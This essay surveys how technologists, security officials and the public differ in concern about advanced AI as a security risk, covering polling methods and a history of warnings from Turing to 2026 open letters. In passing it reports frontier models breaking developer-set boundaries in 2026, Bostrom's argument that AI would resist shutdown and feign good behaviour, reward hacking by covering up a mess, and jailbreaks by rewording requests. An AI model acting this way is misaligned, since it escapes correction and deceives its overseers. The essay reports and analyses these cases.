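# How technologists and non-specialists differ in their concerns about advanced AI as a security risk

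## The groups, the risks and the ways of measuring concern

Advanced AI usually means general-purpose systems that can write code, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, as well as the more capable systems that companies hope to build next. Generals, novelists, a large share of the public and the engineers who make such systems have all called them a security risk, but they have often had different dangers in mind. The usual ways of measuring concern can also produce opposite results about which group worries most.

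Two results from 2026 illustrate the difficulty. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a similar finding two weeks earlier. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), however, members of the public gave only a 35 percent chance to a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it 62 percent.

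### Who the groups are

A technologist is anyone who builds AI systems or does research on them, including university researchers and the staff and leaders of AI companies. Technologists may disagree with each other, since a chief executive has investors to reassure and a professor usually doesn't. An AI-risk specialist studies or helps to govern the harms from AI, and may never have trained a model. National security practitioners are current or former officials, officers and advisers in defence, intelligence, diplomacy or weapons policy. General commentators write or speak publicly about AI without working on it, and include politicians, columnists and physicists with views on machine minds. The public means the adults a pollster samples to represent a country. "Non-specialist" covers both the public and general commentators.

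A loose definition of "technologist" can hide a difference between technologists and the public. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41 percent of Americans and 43 percent of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. But the second group can include salespeople and payroll clerks, so the similar figures are poor evidence about the views of people who train models.

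"Expert" is harder to interpret, because it can refer to expertise in AI, security or forecasting. The 62 percent came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. Of the 277 experts who responded to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 97 did research at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. Technologists therefore made up at most 43 percent of the respondents, even if everyone who worked in industry builds AI. The 272 experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* were just as mixed, and included professors, government policymakers, risk managers from financial firms and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. They took part in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their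 own.

Security expertise is another distinct kind. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people, of whom 87 percent had served or were serving in the U.S. government, with a median of ten years there. More than 93 percent had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, though this doesn't mean they had built AI systems. An officer who has worked on nuclear early warning knows how a false alarm travels up a chain of command, and a machine-learning researcher knows why the software might raise one, but neither is necessarily good at estimating the odds of future events.

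Researchers select superforecasters for their unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Their forecasts can differ sharply from those of subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports two groups' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning that humanity dies out or permanently loses power over its future. The "concerned" group, made up of domain experts, put the chance at 20 percent, while the "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The Institute brought these 22 people together because they disagreed, so the gap is wider than one should expect between typical domain experts and superforecasters.

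### Three families of risk

Most classifications sort AI risks by what causes the harm. Misuse is harm that people cause by deliberately using AI as a tool. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks.

Unintended behaviour occurs when an AI system does something harmful that neither its makers nor its users wanted. Everyday examples include faulty code and invented facts. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a more alarming case from the summer of 2026, when several frontier models broke through the boundaries their developers had set and acted against real computer systems. The severe form of unintended behaviour is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system.

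Societal disruption can occur without an attacker, even when AI works as intended. Bengio and colleagues find no effect of AI on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. This category also includes concentrated power and declining agreement on basic facts.

This family of risks entered the discussion later than the other two. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that analysts had sorted every risk into misuse or accidents. The abstract published by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, gives AI's power to destabilise nuclear deterrence as an example of what this left out. Two states might each add working AI software to their early-warning systems for good reasons and still end up with less time to think in a crisis.

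Researchers use different names for the families of risk, and the names are not exact synonyms. Bengio and colleagues list malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. A misaligned system pursues goals its makers did not intend, so few people would use that word for a chatbot that gets a date wrong, although it has malfunctioned. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so an EU official and a sociologist may agree that a risk is systemic but mean different things.

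Misuse and unintended behaviour can also overlap when a model helps somebody design a weapon. If a terrorist asks a model without safeguards for instructions and gets them, that is misuse, and the model has worked as built. If a chemist asks for drug candidates and the model proposes a compound that turns out to be a nerve agent, which its safety check misses, that is unintended behaviour, because nobody meant harm. A more familiar worry is that a model trained to refuse weapons questions will answer them when a user rewords the request or splits it into small steps, which still sometimes works according to Bengio and colleagues. That is misuse, but the model has also failed to behave as its developer intended.

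Negligence is also hard to classify as either accident or misuse. A company might release a system it has barely tested, without intending any harm. In the comments under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader placed such disasters between the two categories. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

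Pollsters sometimes combine different families of risk in a single question. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for an advocacy group, asked whether AI could soon "be used in ways that are dangerous", with weapons development "or blackmailing users" as the examples. Sixty-three percent of adults answered yes. Some presumably had a terrorist in mind and others a rogue chatbot, and there is no way to separate the two.

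### Three meanings of "security risk"

For a defence official, a security risk is a danger to a state. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), a summary of the American intelligence agencies' yearly survey of threats, treats AI largely as this kind of risk. It describes China as the strongest competitor, aiming to displace U.S. leadership by 2030. Losing a technological lead may weaken a country without killing anybody.

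For many AI-risk specialists, a security risk is a danger to people's lives anywhere in the world. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asks about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, a measure that counts deaths equally in every country.

Software engineers use "security risk" to mean a weakness in a computer system. AI can find such weaknesses in other people's software, and it has weaknesses of its own that let an attacker extract data or change what the system does. CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, mentions both adversarial compromise of military AI and misalignment. The two might look identical on a battlefield, since in either case the machine does something its commander did not want, but keeping out an intruder requires a different remedy from correcting a badly trained model.

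The MIT researchers kept the three meanings separate. Their list of risks has one entry for security vulnerabilities in AI systems and another for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. They treat "national security" as a sector of the economy and define it as the armed forces. Few surveys distinguish the meanings this carefully. A single event can also fit all three. For example, an AI-driven attack on a power grid would exploit a software flaw, kill hospital patients and weaken the state.

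### Five ways of measuring concern

On a rating scale, people place themselves somewhere between "not concerned" and "very concerned". The method is quick and works with people who have never thought about the subject. But respondents can be very concerned about twenty things at once, and their ratings don't show how likely they think each one is. Ratings also depend on who the question says is at risk. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40.3 percent of Americans saw generative AI as very or extremely risky for society, 32 percent for the average American and 23 percent for themselves.

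Ranking and forced-choice questions show which risk concerns people more, but not how much either one concerns them. People who are terrified of both risks must still put one lower, as must people who fear neither. When Quinnipiac's pollsters asked which was more concerning, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed practitioners, 72 percent of whom put adversarial misuse among their top three threats, compared with 39 percent for humans gradually ceding agency to AI. The lower ranking doesn't mean the practitioners thought loss of control was remote, since their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent.

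An open question, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?", measures salience, meaning whether people name a risk without being given a list. Researchers then have to sort the answers into categories, which leaves room for judgement. Omissions are also hard to interpret, because a person who doesn't mention bioweapons may have dismissed the risk or may not have thought of it.

A probability estimate gives the chance that a defined event will happen by a fixed date, and it can later be compared with what happened. The estimate depends heavily on how the event is defined. For MIT's experts, more than $100 billion in damage was enough to count as a catastrophe, whereas in the LEAP survey $100 billion marked a lesser "major harm event". Many people are also unused to giving probabilities, and some say 50 percent when they mean they have no idea.

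Published statements, such as books, testimony, newspaper columns and open letters, are the oldest kind of evidence. They contain reasons, which multiple-choice survey answers do not. But writers choose the timing, wording and audience, and people who sign a letter drafted by someone else may have considerable private doubts about it.

Imagine a retired teacher and an AI engineer, both invented, who answer in all five ways.

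| Measure | The teacher | The engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating: could AI threaten human survival? | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned |
| Ranking: your two most important political issues | Cost of living, health care | AI, housing |
| Open question: what worries you about AI? | Scam calls in her grandson's voice | Systems that ignore instructions |
| Probability that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
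| Published statement | None | Signed an open letter |

The teacher reports more concern on the rating scale, but the engineer's probability estimate is five times hers. A historian who relied on published statements would miss the teacher's views entirely. Her answers are consistent with each other. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so a 2 percent chance of losing them means an expected 16 million deaths, which is enough reason to be very concerned. She ranks the cost of living first because it affects her every week.

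*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters called human extinction from AI likely, while only 6 percent of the sample listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters called extinction likely but did not list AI. The title's "don't care" overstates this result, since the ranking shows only that these voters put two other issues first.

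Much of the puzzle in the 2026 figures comes from comparing different kinds of measurement. Quinnipiac's 73 percent is a share of people, while LEAP's 35 and 62 percent are probabilities, so the gap between them is meaningless and all three could be accurate. There is still a real difference within LEAP, where the public and the experts answered the same question and the experts gave the higher probability.

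### Samples and who ends up in them

Pollsters infer what a whole country thinks from the answers of one or two thousand people. If the people who take part are a random sample, the error is easy to estimate. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the true figure lies within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the result in about 95 percent of samples. When *p* is one half, this margin is 2.19 percentage points for 2,000 people, as printed on the Demand Progress poll, and 9.3 points for 111 people.

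The margin-of-error formula doesn't account for people who decline to answer. The response rate is the share of those invited who reply, and a low rate can bias the results when the people who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose a survey team writes to 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 300 are worried about loss of control. The worried researchers find the questionnaire interesting, and 30 percent of them return it, compared with 10 percent of the other 700. The team receives 90 replies from worried researchers and 70 from the rest, so it reports that 56 percent of respondents are worried, when the true figure is 30 percent. Self-selection causes this error, and inviting ten times as many people would give the same 56 percent with a smaller margin of error.

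Pollsters try to correct for unrepresentative samples by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others until the sample resembles the population. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) weights its adult samples by region, gender, age, education, race, party and 2024 vote, and notes that unmeasured factors may remain. Interest in AI could be one of them. LEAP's "public" consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier research, whom the organisers reweight to match the country's demographics. Their 35 percent may therefore differ from what a randomly chosen person would say.

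The problem is harder with specialists because there is no census of national security practitioners or AI-risk specialists to weight against. In their foreword to the practitioner survey, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner present its sample of over 100 as a guard against bias in either direction, but a larger sample does not correct for bias in who chooses to respond. An official who already fears AI has more reason than an indifferent colleague to answer 70 questions about it. This is particularly true here because the Future of Life Institute, which supports the project, hosts a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. It is unclear how many indifferent officials did not take part, though this doesn't make the answers wrong.

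Open letters are an extreme case of self-selection because everyone who signs one endorses its message. In August 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers from frontier AI companies signed a letter warning that AI development could outrun human control. The number of their colleagues who read it and did not sign is unknown.

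## Warnings and dismissals in print, 1950 to 2022

Few researchers surveyed anyone about the dangers of AI before the 2010s, so earlier opinion survives mainly in lectures, essays, fiction and the press. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, called it absurd to look for the answer to "Can machines think?" in a Gallup poll.

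### The founders and their critics

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and said that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He gave this warning only briefly and offered no remedy.

Novelists had the idea first. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of arguments about AI as a possible catastrophe, starts with the English writer Samuel Butler, who in 1863 urged people to destroy every machine before machines gained supremacy. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill all but one person. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots ordered to guard people from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. Muehlhauser, who ran an organisation devoted to the risks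 of advanced AI, was collecting new arguments, so his timeline can show who had an idea early but not how many people believed it.

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made a point much like Williamson's as an engineering argument. He began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) by disputing a belief he attributed to "the man in the street", that nothing comes out of a machine that its makers didn't put in, so they can always control it. His counterexample was a program that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of training, could beat the man who wrote it.

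Wiener thought the speed of machines added to the danger. People might eventually understand any machine they built, but perhaps not until long after it had finished its task. He imagined a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory does what it was programmed to do, but its owner gave it the wrong goal. Wiener advised people to be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

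Wiener, a technologist, was alarmed by the risk of unintended behaviour in machines and thought the public was complacent. He saw this risk in nuclear war. He argued that nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules at the cost of national survival.

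Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. In a passage reprinted by Today in Science History, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's. Wiener could have accepted most of this, but he was worried by the same literal obedience that reassured Samuel, because the owner of the bottle factory gets exactly what he asked for. Samuel had a good answer to the fear that a machine would rebel, but a weaker one to the fear that it would be given a badly chosen goal. He did not change his mind. Later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he commented on another of Wiener's papers and wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

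Newspapers simplified Wiener's argument. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new* reproduces a clipping about him headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil", although nothing in his bottle factory example is evil.

By 1964 all three families of risk had appeared in the American business and news magazines. In an interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said that computers would take many more jobs and that they could doom mankind "if we let them". He had been predicting the job losses since 1950, when he wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that demand for purely repetitive factory labour would end abruptly. The magazine also interviewed Robert Fano, who directed MIT's largest computing project and was more worried about the people using computers. He said that a computer in irresponsible hands could be a dangerous weapon, just like a knife, but that nobody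 would think of banning knives.

*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in *Fortune*, was an early attempt to say which group feared what. Burck attributed the fear of mass unemployment to "the columnists and commentators". He also described fears that machines would become superior to people and that people would hand over moral and social decisions to machines. On machine superiority, he cited Samuel, who guessed that the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. On handing over decisions, he cited the engineer David Johnson and the psychologist Arthur Kobler, who had also warned that military computers might react too fast for the officers nominally in charge. Burck thought their case one-sided, but conceded that only fools would ignore it. His division of fears between groups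 was a journalist's impression, and he gave no figures for it.

I. J. Good, a statistician who broke codes with Turing during the war, made the argument that later writers quoted most. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his incorrect forecast that this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century.

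Good saw both promise and danger in ultraintelligent machines. He opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The collection on organism.earth omits this proviso, but a book extract on Bookmate includes it. In 1959, he had written that the outcome might be utopia or extermination. According to Muehlhauser, by 1970 Good wanted an association to study the safeguards and doubted that people could simply switch the machine off, since it could persuade them to appoint operators of its own choosing. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good, late in life, suspected he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival".

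### Judgment and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that people should never let computers make important decisions, even if artificial intelligence proved possible. His argument did not depend on computers being clever or disobedient. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks back into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily they confided in it. According to Just Tech's summary of his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding from choosing. He held that deciding is a matter of calculation, which a programmer can hand to a machine, but that choosing takes judgment, which draws on compassion and wisdom that computers will always lack.

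Weizenbaum feared societal disruption, and would have objected to a court handing sentencing to a program even if the program worked perfectly. He also worried about misuse. He suspected that governments would be the main customers for machines that understand speech, because they could use them to monitor telephone calls.

Some of Weizenbaum's colleagues saw merit in his book. Buchanan (1976), an AI researcher at Stanford, wrote in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* that readers could benefit from the book's challenge to sharpen their moral criteria. Lederberg (1976), a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who had helped start an AI project at Stanford, found both well-reasoned analysis and "passionate pleading" in it.

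The most bitter quarrel was between Weizenbaum and John McCarthy, who had named the field of artificial intelligence. Weizenbaum (1976) complained that McCarthy had misread him as arguing, among other things, that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. He said his main point was that no single way of seeing the world, whether through computers, science or religion, is enough to understand it. The two men were partly answering different questions, since a better program would not refute Weizenbaum's view that some decisions should remain with people.

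### *WarGames* and the computer security directive

In the film *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager breaks into a computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command. He thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a third world war. The computer has learned strategy by playing simulated wars and tries to win the teenager's game with real missiles, which is close to what Wiener had feared in 1960.

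Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David the weekend it came out, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. A few days later he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". An extract from Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* on Barnes & Noble's site describes the fifteen months of memos, studies and meetings that followed. They ended on 17 September 1984, when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

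The story is probably true, but it has fewer independent sources than its many retellings suggest. New America and most other outlets took it from Kaplan, who published his book more than thirty years after the meeting. The directive is certainly real, and Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) quotes its call for a "comprehensive and coordinated approach" to protecting the government's systems. The directive doesn't mention the film. It justifies the policy by how easily foreign powers, as well as terrorists and criminals, could exploit electronic systems. A 1984 House committee report on a computer crime bill is better evidence of the film's influence at the time, because it cited *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into other machines.

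Popular culture therefore seems to have determined the policy's timing but not supplied the knowledge behind it. FindLaw, again following Kaplan, notes that a small group of scientists had worried about network security since the first days of ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and that American intelligence was already using similar weaknesses against Russia and China. The directive's main author, Donald Latham, had been an analyst at the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying service. Kaplan (2016) adds that the directive put this agency in charge of securing private computers as well as public ones, until Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, got Congress to override it.

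The officials wrote a policy against misuse by intruders. Their directive did not address the film's other danger, a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons and pursues the wrong goal.

### Bill Joy and the AAAI panel

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but he argued for building them anyway because a more capable civilisation would be more likely to survive viruses, asteroids and other disasters (extract in Muehlhauser). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, argued in 1993 that nobody could keep a superintelligent machine locked up because it would think fast enough to talk its way out.

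Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, reached the opposite conclusion to Moravec in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000. He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations, whereas robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might require little more than knowledge, so small groups or even individuals could cause mass destruction. He added that the products of these technologies might copy themselves and spread out of control. Because he feared both misuse and unintended behaviour, he proposed that scientists give up some lines of research. John Seely Brown, a research director at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a historian, replied that Joy had projected the technology forward without accounting for the effects of laws, markets and public resistance.

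Joy built software but not AI, so his essay is weak evidence of what AI researchers thought. The best early statement of their collective view came from a panel that Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, convened in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, a site chosen to recall the 1975 meeting there at which biologists agreed on limits for genetic engineering.

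In its interim report of August 2009, the panel expressed overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. Its members suggested telling the public why scientists felt comfortable, but they also wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, a sensible precaution against failures like the one in Wiener's bottle factory example. John Markoff of *The New York Times* reported that the panel paid particular attention to crime, and asked what a criminal could do with a speech synthesiser that could pass for human.

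The panel's members were invited, not sampled, so its views don't show how common scepticism was in the field. Some technologists outside the panel were worried. In 2011 Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before, told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century, narrowly ahead of an engineered pathogen. A year later the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn proposed a Cambridge centre for "extinction-level" risks, as described in CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*.

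### The superintelligence dispute, 2014 to 2017

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, developed Good's idea into a full argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He claimed that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not care about people. He also claimed that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and resist shutdown, because resources help with nearly everything and a machine can't achieve its goal while switched off. A machine told to make paperclips might therefore turn the Earth into paperclips without any ill will. Tests would provide only limited evidence of safety, since a machine that understood its position might behave well until it was strong enough to pursue its own goals openly.

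Famous people soon repeated the conclusion, usually without the argument. In October 2014, Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, called AI "our biggest existential threat." That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January 2015, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote that he didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

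Several prominent researchers dismissed such warnings. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about anyone developing malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people who worried had confused real advances in narrow tasks with the much harder job of building a mind with its own desires. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

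These replies attack different premises. Brooks's point about malevolence doesn't apply to Bostrom's argument, in which the paperclip machine has no malice, but his point about timing does. Ng's joke depends entirely on timing. Research on controlling superintelligence may be wasted if superintelligence is centuries away, but waiting is a bad plan if it is decades away and the problem takes decades to solve. Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, answered Ng in *Human Compatible* (2019) by comparing AI development to a plan to move people to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

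In a 2016 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, reported asking 193 AAAI fellows when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5 percent said it would take more than 25 years and 25 percent said it would never happen. The essay's title claimed that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity, but Etzioni had not asked them about that. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed this out in the same magazine, and noted that a person can expect something in forty years and still worry about it.

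Russell's position makes it hard to describe the dispute as one between AI insiders and outsiders. He had co-written an article with Hawking in May 2014 that warned against dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction. Legg was building AI for a living. Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he co-founded OpenAI with a group that included Musk, who had been an outsider to AI in 2014. Some outsiders dismissed the concern, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought that people who feared domineering machines were projecting alpha-male psychology onto them.

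The most quoted warnings came from celebrities outside AI research, while AI researchers made the most quoted dismissals. Fame influences whom journalists quote, so this is weak evidence about either group as a whole.

In January 2015, people on both sides signed a mildly worded open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not predict a catastrophe. Its signatories included Hawking, Musk, Russell, DeepMind's founders and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. An attached list of research priorities covered jobs, law, privacy and software verification as well as long-term control, so people might have signed because they feared extinction or because they wanted better testing.

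The institute's second letter, released at an AI conference that July, was narrower and firmer, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by then. They warned of misuse, expecting such weapons to become cheap and to reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. They also had a professional concern, fearing that AI weapons would tarnish their field and provoke a public backlash against it.

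Meanwhile, researchers began turning the philosophical worry into problems they could study in a laboratory. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley discussed a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its objective doesn't include keeping the vase intact, or that earns its reward by covering up a mess instead of cleaning it. Engineers could take an interest in such failures without assuming anything about superintelligence.

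### Misuse and present harms

In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which illustrated misuse with concrete examples, much as the cleaning robot had illustrated unintended behaviour. The 26 came from universities, civil society groups, a defence think tank and OpenAI, and they considered only technology they thought plausible within five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, to make new ones possible, and to make attacks more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. For example, a criminal once had to choose between writing a careful phishing email to one victim and sending a crude one to thousands, but with a language model the same criminal can send thousands of personalised emails.

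In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), but released only a much smaller version, citing the danger of fake news, impersonation and spam. Some researchers called this prudent, while others called it a publicity stunt that kept a useful model from academics. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

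One experiment supported the decision to release the full model. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version about half its size, which was already public, scored 6.72, so holding back the full model would have given little protection. The absence of known misuse is harder to interpret, because successful fakes go unreported and the delay may have helped prevent it.

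Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, worried more about AI itself than about attackers. He published *How the Enlightenment Ends* in *The Atlantic* in June 2018, after a conference talk about a program that had mastered the board game Go. He feared that AI would produce unintended results, change how people think, and reach correct conclusions it could not explain. His concern about unexplained answers recalls Wiener, and his fear for human thought recalls Weizenbaum. He asked for a presidential commission. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created that August, had different priorities. In its 2021 report, it warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", chiefly against China. Its members included Horvitz and other technology executives, so the warning did not come from officials alone.

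Another group of researchers objected that superintelligence and sophisticated attackers were drawing attention away from harms already under way. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled 44.9 percent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, suggested in *The New York Times* the same year that it might be mainly affluent white men who saw an all-powerful machine as the biggest threat, because they faced few others.

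In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' facial analysis systems on 1,270 photographs. The systems misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Such errors count as unintended behaviour in a single system, and they become societal disruption when police forces and employers adopt it widely.

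Emily Bender, Gebru and colleagues, a group of linguists and AI researchers, then extended the criticism to the size of language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) described how ever larger models consume energy, absorb prejudice from unchecked text, and produce fluent sentences that readers mistake for understanding. By 2021 technologists were publishing warnings about extinction, crime and discrimination, and some of the sharpest disagreements were between technologists.

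### What the press printed

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast and Horvitz, partly tests whether the public's worries about AI simply echo fearful newspaper coverage. They searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to June 2016 for mentions of AI, and paid online workers to rate the relevant paragraphs for optimism and to mark particular hopes and fears. Coverage rose sharply after 2009. Throughout the period it was optimistic two to three times as often as it was pessimistic, but the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control was more than three times as large in the study's most recent years as in the 1980s.

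Despite its title, the study measured one newspaper's coverage, not public perception. The newspaper's readers were better educated than most Americans and may not have shared its views. The study is still evidence against the idea that the serious press had been relentlessly frightening about AI.

In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), written for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined where British journalists got their material on AI. They analysed 760 articles from six outlets, published in the first eight months of that year. Nearly 60 percent were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and about six times as many as from government. About 12 percent of the articles mentioned Musk. Right-leaning outlets gave more attention to economics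 and national security, and left-leaning ones to discrimination and privacy, so their readers could come away worried about different risks.

Much of what looks like popular concern may therefore have started with technologists. Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman argued in 2019 that experts' public statements amplify certain threats, including existential risk, and that these threats may owe more to expert discussion than to actual incidents, according to the summary in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025). Non-specialists also influenced specialists, as Reagan's question to Vessey showed.

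### People who left no text

Ordinary people appear in most of these writings only as others described them. Wiener thought they were complacent, though he offered no figures, and the AAAI panel thought they needed reassurance. Officials are missing because NSDD-145 was a confidential directive, and the analysts who already knew how to break into foreign computers had good reason to keep quiet. Company researchers could publish, but sometimes faced consequences. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, which managers had wanted her to withdraw or take her name off.

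The largest gap in the printed record is probably the views of researchers who never thought them worth an essay. Researchers who think a machine takeover is nonsense, or who are mildly worried but busy, have little reason to write about it. The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, was an early attempt to ask such people directly.

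## Open letters and public statements, 2023 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, open letters became a common way to warn about AI. Letters are easier to compare than essays because everyone who signs one endorses the same text, though not always for the same reasons. The table lists the five most prominent letters.

| Statement | Demand | Risks stressed | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
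| Pause letter (March 2023) | All AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Loss of control, lost jobs, propaganda | Over 33,000 |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | The world makes the risk of extinction from AI a priority | Existential risk, with no cause given | Over 350 at launch |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | Governments agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do | All three families | Over 200 people and 70 organisations at launch |
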